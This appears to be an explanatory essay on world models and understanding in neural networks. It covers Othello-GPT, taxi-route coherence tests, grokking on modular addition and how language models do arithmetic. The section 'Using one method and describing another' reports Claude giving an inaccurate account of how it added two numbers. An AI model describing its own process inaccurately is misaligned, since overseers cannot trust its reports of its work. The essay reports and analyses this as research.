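In a 2024 discussion of language models, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul said that a world model must preserve the structure of what it represents and must guide behaviour. A model can preserve only some of that structure. The map of the London Underground, for example, preserves the order of the stations and the places where lines cross, but not the distances. The map doesn't guide the behaviour of someone who has it on the wall but always asks the staff for directions. Chen and colleagues treat having a world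 model as the typical way to meet the internal criterion.

Claims about world models vary in strength. For a taxi driver, tracking means always knowing which corner she is at. Coherence means that what she knows about all the corners fits together into one street plan, so it makes no difference which way she arrived. Simulation means trying out a route in her head before she drives it. Most of the evidence about networks concerns tracking, but people on both sides of the argument often treat it as evidence about all three.

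### Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore alter squares far from the new disc.

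The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, such as E3, D3, C4. The lists didn't indicate that there was a board or that C4 is next to C5, so the network started with 60 unrelated symbols. It was trained to predict the next move, not to win. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

To check that the network hadn't simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The new copy still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Some positions from the missing games can also arise from other openings, but the network had received only moves and had never been given positions.

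The researchers then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. Non-linear probes, which are small networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. A probe that complicated might have computed the board itself from a record of the moves, but the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network.

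Finally, the researchers changed the network's internal board. Turning the disc on E6 from white to black makes some moves legal and others illegal. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified E6 as black, and repeated this at several layers because later ones partly restored the original disc. They then counted an error for each legal move missing from the network's top choices and each illegal move included in them. Measured against the altered board, the network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 trials, compared with 2.68 without the edits.

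Editing the Othello network's internal board worked as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach as it did on reachable ones. One example, from Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* in The Gradient, is a board with two separate blocks of discs. No list of moves could have taught the network what to play there, so this is the best evidence that it uses the internal board and not just familiar sequences.

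Li explains the result with a story about a crow that listens at a window while two friends call out their Othello moves, and begins calling out legal moves too. Later the friends find birdseed on the sill, laid out like their board. One of them rearranges the seeds, and the crow's next move is legal only in the new position. Li doesn't say whether the crow understands Othello. It might know nothing about winning, for example, and training on random games didn't require Othello-GPT to represent winning either.

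### Mine and yours

The linear probes' failure was puzzling, because researchers have found many other features that correspond to simple directions. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced the failure to the labels the probes were trained to predict. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. Training linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead raised their accuracy from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

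A little algebra shows why this matters. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 for an opponent's disc. The colour of the disc is then

c = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, and those two cases average out to (0, 0). The two cases in which it is white also average out to (0, 0). A linear probe's score for an average is the average of its scores, so it would have to give (0, 0) a positive score for black and a negative one for white. No linear probe can do that. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself, which is probably why Li's succeeded.

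The right description also made editing the board simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations, and got an average of 0.10 errors. They also erased discs, which never happens in Othello, with an average of only 0.02 errors.

People naturally describe an Othello board in black and white, but colours as such are of little use to a network that has to find legal moves for whoever plays next. So when researchers fail to find a world model, the reason may only be that they described the domain in terms the network doesn't use. This is a difficulty for the internal criterion, because most things people talk about have many more sensible descriptions to try than Othello does.

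### A board made from rules of thumb

Othello-GPT has to combine information from many moves at once. It can't update a board after each move for a whole game, as a person following the game does, because it would need a layer for every move, and it has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a forum post by jylin04, Karvonen and others, examined how the network works out the state of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result: the network's computations look like a collection of rules of thumb rather than a coherent model of the game. For example, one rule might cover only three squares, so that when a player moves at D3, D4 becomes theirs if the opponent held it and the player already holds D5. A general procedure would instead search outwards from any square in every direction.

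The network's behavior late in the game also suggests that it uses more than one method. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the correct board first appeared with the layer where the correct set of legal moves first appeared. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The internal board also became less accurate. Near the end, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough. But editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in the second half of the game, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the network was still using it.

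These findings are stronger evidence against Othello-GPT having a single, simple mechanism than against its having a world model. Yildirim and Paul's conditions concern what a representation preserves and what it does, not how the system computes it. An internal board computed from hundreds of local rules still counts as a world model if it is nearly always accurate and the network uses it to choose moves.

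Rules of thumb can fail when circumstances change. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions in photographs. It did well on photographs like those it was trained on, but it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler. To tell whether a network's local rules amount to a model of a whole domain, researchers need to test how consistent its answers are.

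### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* and tried it on networks trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated a route for each as a list of compass directions. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, others from shortest routes adjusted for imaginary traffic, and others from routes that wandered at random. Given the start, the destination and the directions so far, each network learned to predict the next direction.

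The networks performed extremely well on ordinary measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. Linear probes could usually recover the current intersection from the networks' activations, which was good evidence that they tracked location, at least in the sense that the activations contained that information.

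A record of legal moves can be misleading, however. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until the board is full. A program that always picks a column at random represents nothing about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because a move is illegal only if its column is full. One has to look many moves ahead to see that the program doesn't track the board.

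Their test therefore looks at sequences of turns and has two parts. If two routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both. The researchers call this compression, because the system should treat many histories as one situation. If two routes lead to different intersections, some continuation should be possible from one and not from the other, which they call distinction. For example, a driver may be able to go two blocks west from one corner but not from another that is closer to the Hudson River.

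The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. To test compression, they took pairs of routes, sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after one route, and checked whether it allowed them all after the other. The network failed for that pair if it rejected even one. To test distinction, they compared the shortest sequences of turns that separate two intersections on the real map with those that separate them according to the network. Precision is the share of the network's sequences that also separate the intersections on the real map, and recall is the share of the real map's sequences that the network also finds.

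| Trained on | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low scores for the two networks trained on shortest routes are partly due to the test, which used random walks, a kind of route those networks had never encountered. A network that has learned only efficient routes might also give a legal but pointless turn a very low probability because nobody would take it, rather than because it treats the street as closed. Neither explanation applies to the network trained on random routes, which failed on compression half the time, although it scored 100% when the researchers looked only one turn ahead.

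They also drew the map that the network's directions implied, using real streets wherever possible and adding a new one only when no real street allowed the direction given. The result had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional slips don't explain the strange streets. The network itself may not contain this map or any other, since the researchers drew only the streets that its directions would require.

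Whether this matters in practice depends on the training. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69% of the time instead of 99%. With 10% replaced, it almost never did. The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced. Random routes include many of the mistakes and diversions that efficient routes leave out, so they provide much more information about where other turns would lead.

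The same pattern appeared when Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction, and it kept making legal moves however often they replaced its choices. The version trained on about 100,000 championship games scored zero on compression and could not keep making legal moves after a few replacements. The editing experiments used the version trained on random games, so there is good evidence of both tracking and coherence in that network, at least for continuing a game.

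### Planets without gravity

Kepler could predict where the planets would be without knowing why they moved as they did. Newton's laws explained Kepler's orbits and also applied to many problems that Kepler's laws didn't cover. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned anything like Newton's laws.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. It was almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean that its predictions accounted for all the variation in position). Next, they trained it further on a small number of examples that gave the force on a planet, and had it predict the rest. For a planet and a sun with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, Newton's law is

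F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers then ran a program that searches for the simplest formula to fit the network's predictions. On five different samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

According to Newton, doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter, but this formula doesn't include distance, so doubling it wouldn't change the force. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

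That comparison is not entirely fair. In these simulations a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, so a network that receives only positions has almost no way to find out the mass. But the researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does carry information about both. It did no better on an easier version of the test, and its formula came out as

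F ∝ m₁ / eʳ

This force at least gets weaker with distance, but it is still not gravity.

The network could have a different world model, closer to Kepler's. It might represent the shape of each ellipse and how far the planet has moved along it, which would be enough to predict positions. Someone who knew only that would understand something about orbits, though less deeply than Newton did. The study is good evidence that the network hadn't learned a law of force that it could apply to new questions, but weaker evidence that nothing inside the network preserved the structure of the orbits.

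Vafa and colleagues also used a more general version of this test, which examines how a network generalizes from a few new examples. For Othello, they assigned every board a 0 or a 1 at random, gave a network 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different lists of moves leading to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the network is uninformative, a transformer (the usual design for language models) that had already learned Othello scored 0.70, and one with no previous training scored 0.71. Learning the game apparently hadn't made the network more likely to group lists of moves by the board they produce.

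This seems to contradict the 2024 result, in which Othello-GPT passed. Another finding in the same study may explain why. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. It recovered enough of the board to choose the next move. Two boards with the same legal moves may lead to different games later, but the network receives the full list of moves played so far at every turn, so it doesn't have to represent the difference until it affects which moves are legal. It could therefore continue games consistently without a representation of the board that it could readily use for other tasks.

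A person who understands Othello can easily say which player has more discs in the top half of the board, although the rules never require it. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on questions like this and found that the networks that were better at grouping inputs by board position also learned to answer the questions better. If understanding a domain includes the ability to use knowledge for new purposes, a coherent model for one task is not enough for understanding.

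### From board games to language

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* calls the two Othello-GPT studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop world models. Researchers have since trained language models of several other designs and sizes on Othello and found that they also learn features for the board, so the result is less likely to depend on one network. But Othello-GPT learned only Othello, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text represents the situations that text describes.

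Othello is also an unusually easy case because the current position and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal, regardless of the earlier moves. No such summary exists for a novel or a conversation about a divorce, where almost any detail might matter later. According to The Gradient, researchers also know the full state of an Othello board, but at best a small part of the world that a large language model would have to represent.

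Some studies have nevertheless looked for representations of situations in models of ordinary language. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021) fine-tuned two language models on simple descriptions of changing situations, such as somebody pouring coloured liquids from one beaker to another. Each sentence changes a few things and leaves the rest alone, as a move does in Othello. Probes could partly recover the current situation from the models' activations, though Li and colleagues say only that the information is "at least weakly encoded".

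Other studies have looked for stable facts about the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of places and trained linear probes on the activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same with dates, using the names of historical figures and works of art. The probes worked well, so the activations carried information about where places are and when people lived. Relations between places on the globe appear as relations between directions in the activations, much as a map preserves them.

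A probe may be able to read a city's coordinates from a model even if the model doesn't use them to decide whether Paris is closer to Madrid or Rome. The model might have learned separate facts about each pair. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and one unnamed city, identified only by a code. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it. No single distance identifies Paris, so the model had to combine several of them during training. This is better evidence than a successful probe that the model connected and used what it had learned about distances, though an experiment with one city can't show how far this extends.

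The coherence test gave a less favourable result for the language models of 2024. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled who sat where. The researchers then gave it different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model treats such sets as equivalent, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

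These models are now old, and the test was strict, because a model failed if it treated the two sets of clues differently on even one of five further statements. People also often miss that two descriptions mean the same thing, but a person who draws three chairs and fills in the possibilities won't, and the models were allowed to reason step by step. The models' success on the complete puzzles therefore came from something less general than tracking which arrangements were still possible.

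Beckmann and Queloz would expect these mixed results, since they think cruder methods persist alongside understanding. The same language model could represent where Paris is, track the contents of a few beakers imperfectly, and answer a question about seating from the form of the clues. Saying only that the model has or lacks a "world model" would hide most of what researchers have found.

### Trying things out

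A system can track a situation coherently but be unable to try out alternatives. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board, so the representation could be used to answer a what-if question. But the researchers supplied the alternative themselves. A player who simulates would imagine several moves, follow each to the resulting position, and choose between them. Othello-GPT's training did not require this, since the model only had to find a legal move.

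Some game-playing systems do simulate. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, tries out sequences of moves before it plays one, but its developers gave it the rules. A later program, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions to look ahead. It therefore learned its model of the game, although people wrote the search procedure. An ordinary language model has no such procedure built in, so if it simulates, it must either have learned to do so within its layers or do so by writing out the steps.

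Writing out the steps can be a form of simulation. A model that draws the board after each imagined move, and chooses its next move from the drawing, is using a world model in the sense that Yildirim and Paul require, though part of that world model is in the text it writes. People use diagrams of chairs in the same way. It therefore matters whether S in "S understands T" is the network alone or the network together with its text, because a network that can track a position for only ten moves on its own may track it for fifty if it draws the board.

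Researchers could apply the same idea to the question about a warmer Arctic and flights from London to New York. They would look for internal states that represent the temperature at the pole, the temperature difference between the pole and the tropics, and the strength of the wind. Then they would change the state for polar temperature and check whether the other two states, and the model's answer about flight times, changed in the right direction. If the model had only stored a sentence about the jet stream, there would be little reason to expect this change to affect its representation of the wind. They would also need to test cases that nobody is likely to have written about, such as a planet that is warmest at its poles.

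## From memorised cases to general procedures

Much of the evidence about how networks get from storing answers to computing them comes from arithmetic, because researchers can train a network on some sums, hold back the rest, and compare what it learns with methods of adding that people already understand. It is harder to check whether a language model has read a sentence about Arctic warming and flight times, because its training text runs to trillions of words.

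### Completing a name nobody has used before

One of the simplest general procedures in language models involves no arithmetic. Suppose a story introduces a Dr Velmora Quist, whom the author has just made up, and a page later the text reads "Velmora". A language model will probably continue with "Quist", although the name can't have been in its training text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the parts that do this. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head is an attention head that completes sequences of the form

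A B … A → B

Beckmann and Queloz explain that the induction head relies on a second head in an earlier layer. Assuming each name is one token, when the network processes the first "Quist", the early head reads the previous token and adds information to the activation for "Quist" that marks it as coming after "Velmora". When "Velmora" appears again, the induction head searches the earlier text for a token with that mark, finds "Quist" and raises the probability that "Quist" comes next.

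The induction head's procedure does not depend on what the tokens are, so it works as well on random strings as on "Marie Curie". A model that had only stored common word pairs would have nothing to put after a made-up name like "Velmora". But a photocopier also copies regardless of content, so this kind of generality can't be enough for understanding. Beckmann and Queloz agree that the induction head does not grasp a principle, because it doesn't connect any facts. The best evidence for induction heads comes from small models, where researchers can intervene on them directly, while the evidence from large models is mostly behavioural.

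### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

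There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network repeatedly on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, with no sign that 55 comes after 54.

The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on questions it had never received, as a stored table would. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. One of the researchers had discovered this delayed jump by forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. It is called grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

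The network had begun as something like LOOK-UP, the imaginary table of falling times, and ended as something like EQUATION. Nanda and colleagues examined its weights and activations to find out what the equation was. They found that the network places the numbers around a circle with 113 steps to a full turn, so the count starts again at 113. Each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 lies at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2. Adding these angles gives 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13.

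The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 55 and 71, this gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine.

The network then has to turn this point back into a number. It gives every candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, the score

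cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to be added and k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The right answer always scores 1. At k = 1 its neighbour 14 scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose the wrong one. At k = 50 each step is nearly half a turn, and 14 scores −0.94. But at that frequency 65 scores 0.998, because 52 such steps lead almost exactly back to where they started.

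Any single frequency has two wrong answers that score 0.998, but they are different ones for each frequency from 1 to 56. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. The one that Nanda and colleagues analysed most closely relied on five. If all five count equally, the scores for 13, its neighbour 14 and one of its two closest rivals are:

| Frequency k | c = 13 | c = 14 | c = 29 |
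|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total, before rounding | 5.00 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

The other close rival, 110, also totals 2.59, and every other wrong answer scores lower.

To check that the network used this method, the researchers removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the network did its task better when reduced to the rule the researchers thought it was following.

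### What happened before the jump

The procedure began forming long before the sudden rise in accuracy that looks like a moment of insight. Nanda and colleagues repeated two tests throughout training, one removing the five frequencies from the network's output and the other removing everything else. Removing the frequencies should do little harm to the performance of a network that has memorised its answers, but much more to that of one that computes them.

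The network memorised the training answers for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the five frequencies damaged its answers to the training questions more and more, so it was relying more on the circles. Its ordinary scores hardly changed during this time, so the shift could not be seen from its answers alone. Its accuracy on unseen questions jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when it lost the memorised answers.

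The researchers trace this to weight decay, which pushes every weight towards zero throughout training. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the circular method does, so once both methods work, weight decay favours the circular one. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched. With enough training data, accuracy on seen and unseen questions improved together, without the delay. Long training alone is therefore not enough to move a network from stored answers to a procedure.

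*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same jump, and similar periodic features, in a network that generates images of the answers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a finding that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for modular addition.

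Modular multiplication seemed to need a much messier method that used every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the method looked messy because of how researchers analysed it. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 2 is 3², because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 4 is 3⁴, because 81 leaves 4. To multiply 2 by 4, you can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7, as is 2 × 4 = 8. When the paper described the numbers by their exponents, it found that the network was multiplying by adding on a circle. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, researchers had missed a general procedure because they were looking for it in the wrong terms.

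### How language models add

A language model is trained on varied text that includes some arithmetic, and it has ample capacity to memorise. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four such models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising arithmetic or following a single robust method.

One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron favours many answers, and the model answers 158 because that number gets the most support overall. Switching off all the neurons for one such pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems.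 Versions of another model, Pythia, saved at different points in training show that it built up such rules of thumb gradually and had relied on them since it first became good at arithmetic.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something closer to the clock in Pythia and two other models. The models represent a number from 0 to 99 by its position on a line, which gives its size, and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, so 3, 13 and 23 share a position on it. Together the line and circles form a kind of helix, and the models appear to build the answer's helix from those of the two numbers being added. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they allow that the clock may be one method among several.

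The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 4 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but like part of a circle when viewed alongside neurons for the other last digits. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports such groups in Llama 3.1 8B. In one layer, 28 neurons carry out most of the computation for addition, and they fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Switching off these neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer, cut the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%.

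The model uses the same neurons to work out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues had expected it to go round a circle of 12 months, since it represents months in a circle. When they copied the relevant activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. It handles weekdays and hours the same way.

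This is impressive by the standard of grasping connections, because the model uses a single procedure for four kinds of question that look quite different. Yet the model could not do arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24 when the researchers explicitly asked for it. A person might fail at that only because she had never heard the word "modulo". Still, the model doesn't seem to have connected its procedure for months to the mathematical description of that procedure.

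### Using one method and describing another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does arithmetic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports features for the digits of the answer in a Llama model, so such features aren't unique to Claude.

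But when asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it is not how Claude had added them.

How much this counts against Claude's understanding depends on what it is supposed to understand. Its ability to explain the school method is some evidence that it understands addition, but the answer suggests that it doesn't understand its own workings and was repeating what people write when asked this question. People can't always describe their own methods either, like the experienced driver who changes gear by the sound of the car. But when someone explains a sum, we usually assume that the explanation and the answer come from the same knowledge. In Claude they seem to have different sources, so a good explanation is weaker evidence of how it will handle the next sum.

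### A committee without a chair

Beckmann and Queloz think arithmetic is typical of language models in this respect. They place the use of a compact general circuit in the highest of three tiers of understanding, but stress that such circuits work alongside memorised answers and crude shortcuts. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

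Some evidence for this view comes from Merullo and colleagues (2025), who removed the weights in a model that matter only for particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

The mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Researchers have found a circuit that detects whether an argument is valid from its form alone. But the model is less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than one concluding that apples are fruits. Other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are and can override the correct result.

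Beckmann and Queloz contrast language models with humans, who prefer to explain as much as possible by as few principles as possible. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice that a shortcut conflicts with a principle and overrule it. Little pushes a language model to settle on one principle, because it has room for many mechanisms and its training rewards whatever improves its predictions. The small network that learned to add on a clock lost its memorised answers only because weight decay penalised the weights that stored them.

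In their later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) are more favourable to the mixture. They argue that the presence of a rule of thumb in a model doesn't show that it fails to understand. Claude's rough estimate would be a poor way to add on its own, and its last-digit rule would be worse, but they work well together. A model can also have more than one good mechanism for a task. They cite a search of GPT-2 that found several circuits with little overlap, each of which could do the same task without the others.

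Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the network trained on Manhattan taxi routes whose directions implied impossible streets, and recovered an accurate street map from its activations. On long journeys and detours, the network represented its position on that map too weakly, and as noise built up it sometimes made a turn that belonged to a different corner. Its routes were unreliable, as earlier tests had shown, but the fault lay in how it used the map.

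This is a fair defence of mixtures whose parts complement each other. It is weaker for mixtures whose parts conflict, because a model's sound procedure for logic is of little help to someone whose answer comes from its other mechanisms.

### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Philip Kitcher held that science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. Daniel Wilkenfeld identified understanding with compression. On his view, roughly, someone understands a subject better if she can generate more useful information about it from a more compact representation. Beckmann and Queloz cite both when they argue that the clock network achieved something like understanding. The network replaced thousands of separate answers with a procedure that also produces the roughly 8,900 answers that were not in its training data.

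The network has more than 200,000 weights, so it is much bigger than the complete table it replaced, which would have 12,769 entries. Weight decay makes the weights smaller but doesn't reduce their number. Beckmann and Queloz point to other measures of a network's complexity, such as the length of its shortest description, which usually fall when a network moves from memorising cases to using a general procedure. The network therefore became more compact in the sense of being simpler than it had been, even though a plain list of answers would take up less space.

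On a less generous reading, the network has found a rule and follows it blindly. The number 113 is built into its frequencies. It can answer what-if questions about the numbers to be added, but nobody can ask it what 55 + 71 would be on a clock with 114 hours, because its input can't specify the size of the clock. A child who understands clocks can work out what would happen if the day had ten hours. EQUATION had the same defect, since it used Earth's gravity on Mars.

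Beckmann and Queloz accept part of this. They call the network's understanding "crystallized", meaning fixed when training ends, and distinguish it from the "fluid" kind, which would let a system find a new principle for a new problem. The usual test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. They note that these puzzles are typically harder for language models than for people, but newer models are much better at them. The clock network's limits therefore don't apply to every network in the same way.

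"Blindly" is also less damaging than it sounds. Wittgenstein thought that people, too, ultimately follow rules blindly, since a rule for applying a rule would itself need interpreting. A person who adds 55 and 71 differs from the network in what else she can do with addition. She can check her answer by subtracting, and she knows that adding the temperatures of two cups of tea won't give the temperature of the tea when they're poured together.

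Compression therefore seems to be an important part of understanding, but not all of it. It explains why the network is closer to understanding after the jump than before, even though it answered the training questions correctly both times. On the internal criterion, there is a good case that the network understands addition on one particular clock, but hardly any that it understands modular arithmetic in general, let alone numbers.

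### Which rule the circuit follows

Knowing the circuit also helps with the problem of "plus" and "quus", where a finite record of answers fits more than one rule. The clock network's training left out about 8,900 questions, each with 113 possible answers, so an astronomical number of answer tables fit its training data. Its procedure produces only one of them. The researchers could also confirm this by testing the network on every question, but nobody can do that for ordinary addition.

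A circuit can also help distinguish a mistake from a different rule, which was a difficulty for the dispositional answer to Kripke. Feucht and colleagues examined questions about months that Llama had got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. When they moved the model's internal state from these questions into an ordinary addition, it produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but gone wrong in turning the sum into a month, which its answers alone couldn't have shown.

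But the same circuit doesn't settle which rule for addition the model follows. Circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers can't distinguish 14 from 114, because both fall at the same point on every circle. By themselves, the circles add modulo 100. When the researchers moved the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14. No sum in the questions about months, weekdays or hours reaches 100, so ordinary addition and addition modulo 100 always give the same answers there, much as plus and quus do for small numbers. To learn which of the two the model as a whole computes, researchers would have to find out how it handles the hundreds. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with longer periods.

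Kripke's sceptic can also question the labels researchers give to a model's parts. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule of thumb if the sums that activated it and the sums that fitted the rule overlapped by more than 60%. They mention a possible neuron that responds to most sums with an even first number but not to 226 − 68. One could say that it detects even numbers but missed one, or that it perfectly detects even numbers other than 226. The first description is simpler, and it explains why the neuron is useful for subtraction.

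## What performance can show

On an ability account, a system understands subtraction if it can subtract, whatever its neurons respond to. Dr Benchmark, who preferred the table of falling times, held a crude version of this view.

On one view, to understand something is to have certain abilities. Chen and colleagues find an early source for this view in Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in how people use it. Others concluded that someone understands "bottle" if she can use the word appropriately in different contexts, regardless of what is in her head. Alan Turing's test is similar, since the result depends only on whether a judge exchanging messages with a machine can tell it from a person. Current accounts differ over which abilities matter. Some emphasise prediction or problem-solving, and others the ability to recognise examples or to choose between rival explanations.

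### From answers to an ability

An ability covers more cases than anyone has observed. Chen and colleagues ask whether EQUATION, if it predicts well how far things fall in a vacuum, understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Its record so far fits both descriptions, much as a record of sums fits both plus and quus.

New cases help to decide whether a model understands, but they vary in how much they differ from the training set. Success on questions that researchers held back from training shows that a model has done more than store answers. The model may still rely on a quirk that those questions share with the training set, such as the rulers in the photographs of skin lesions.

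Altered questions are a harder test because they look like a familiar problem but have a different answer. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems could still fail on variations of the riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. If the riddle is changed to have two kilograms of feathers, a system that merely recognises it without comparing the weights will still answer that they weigh the same.

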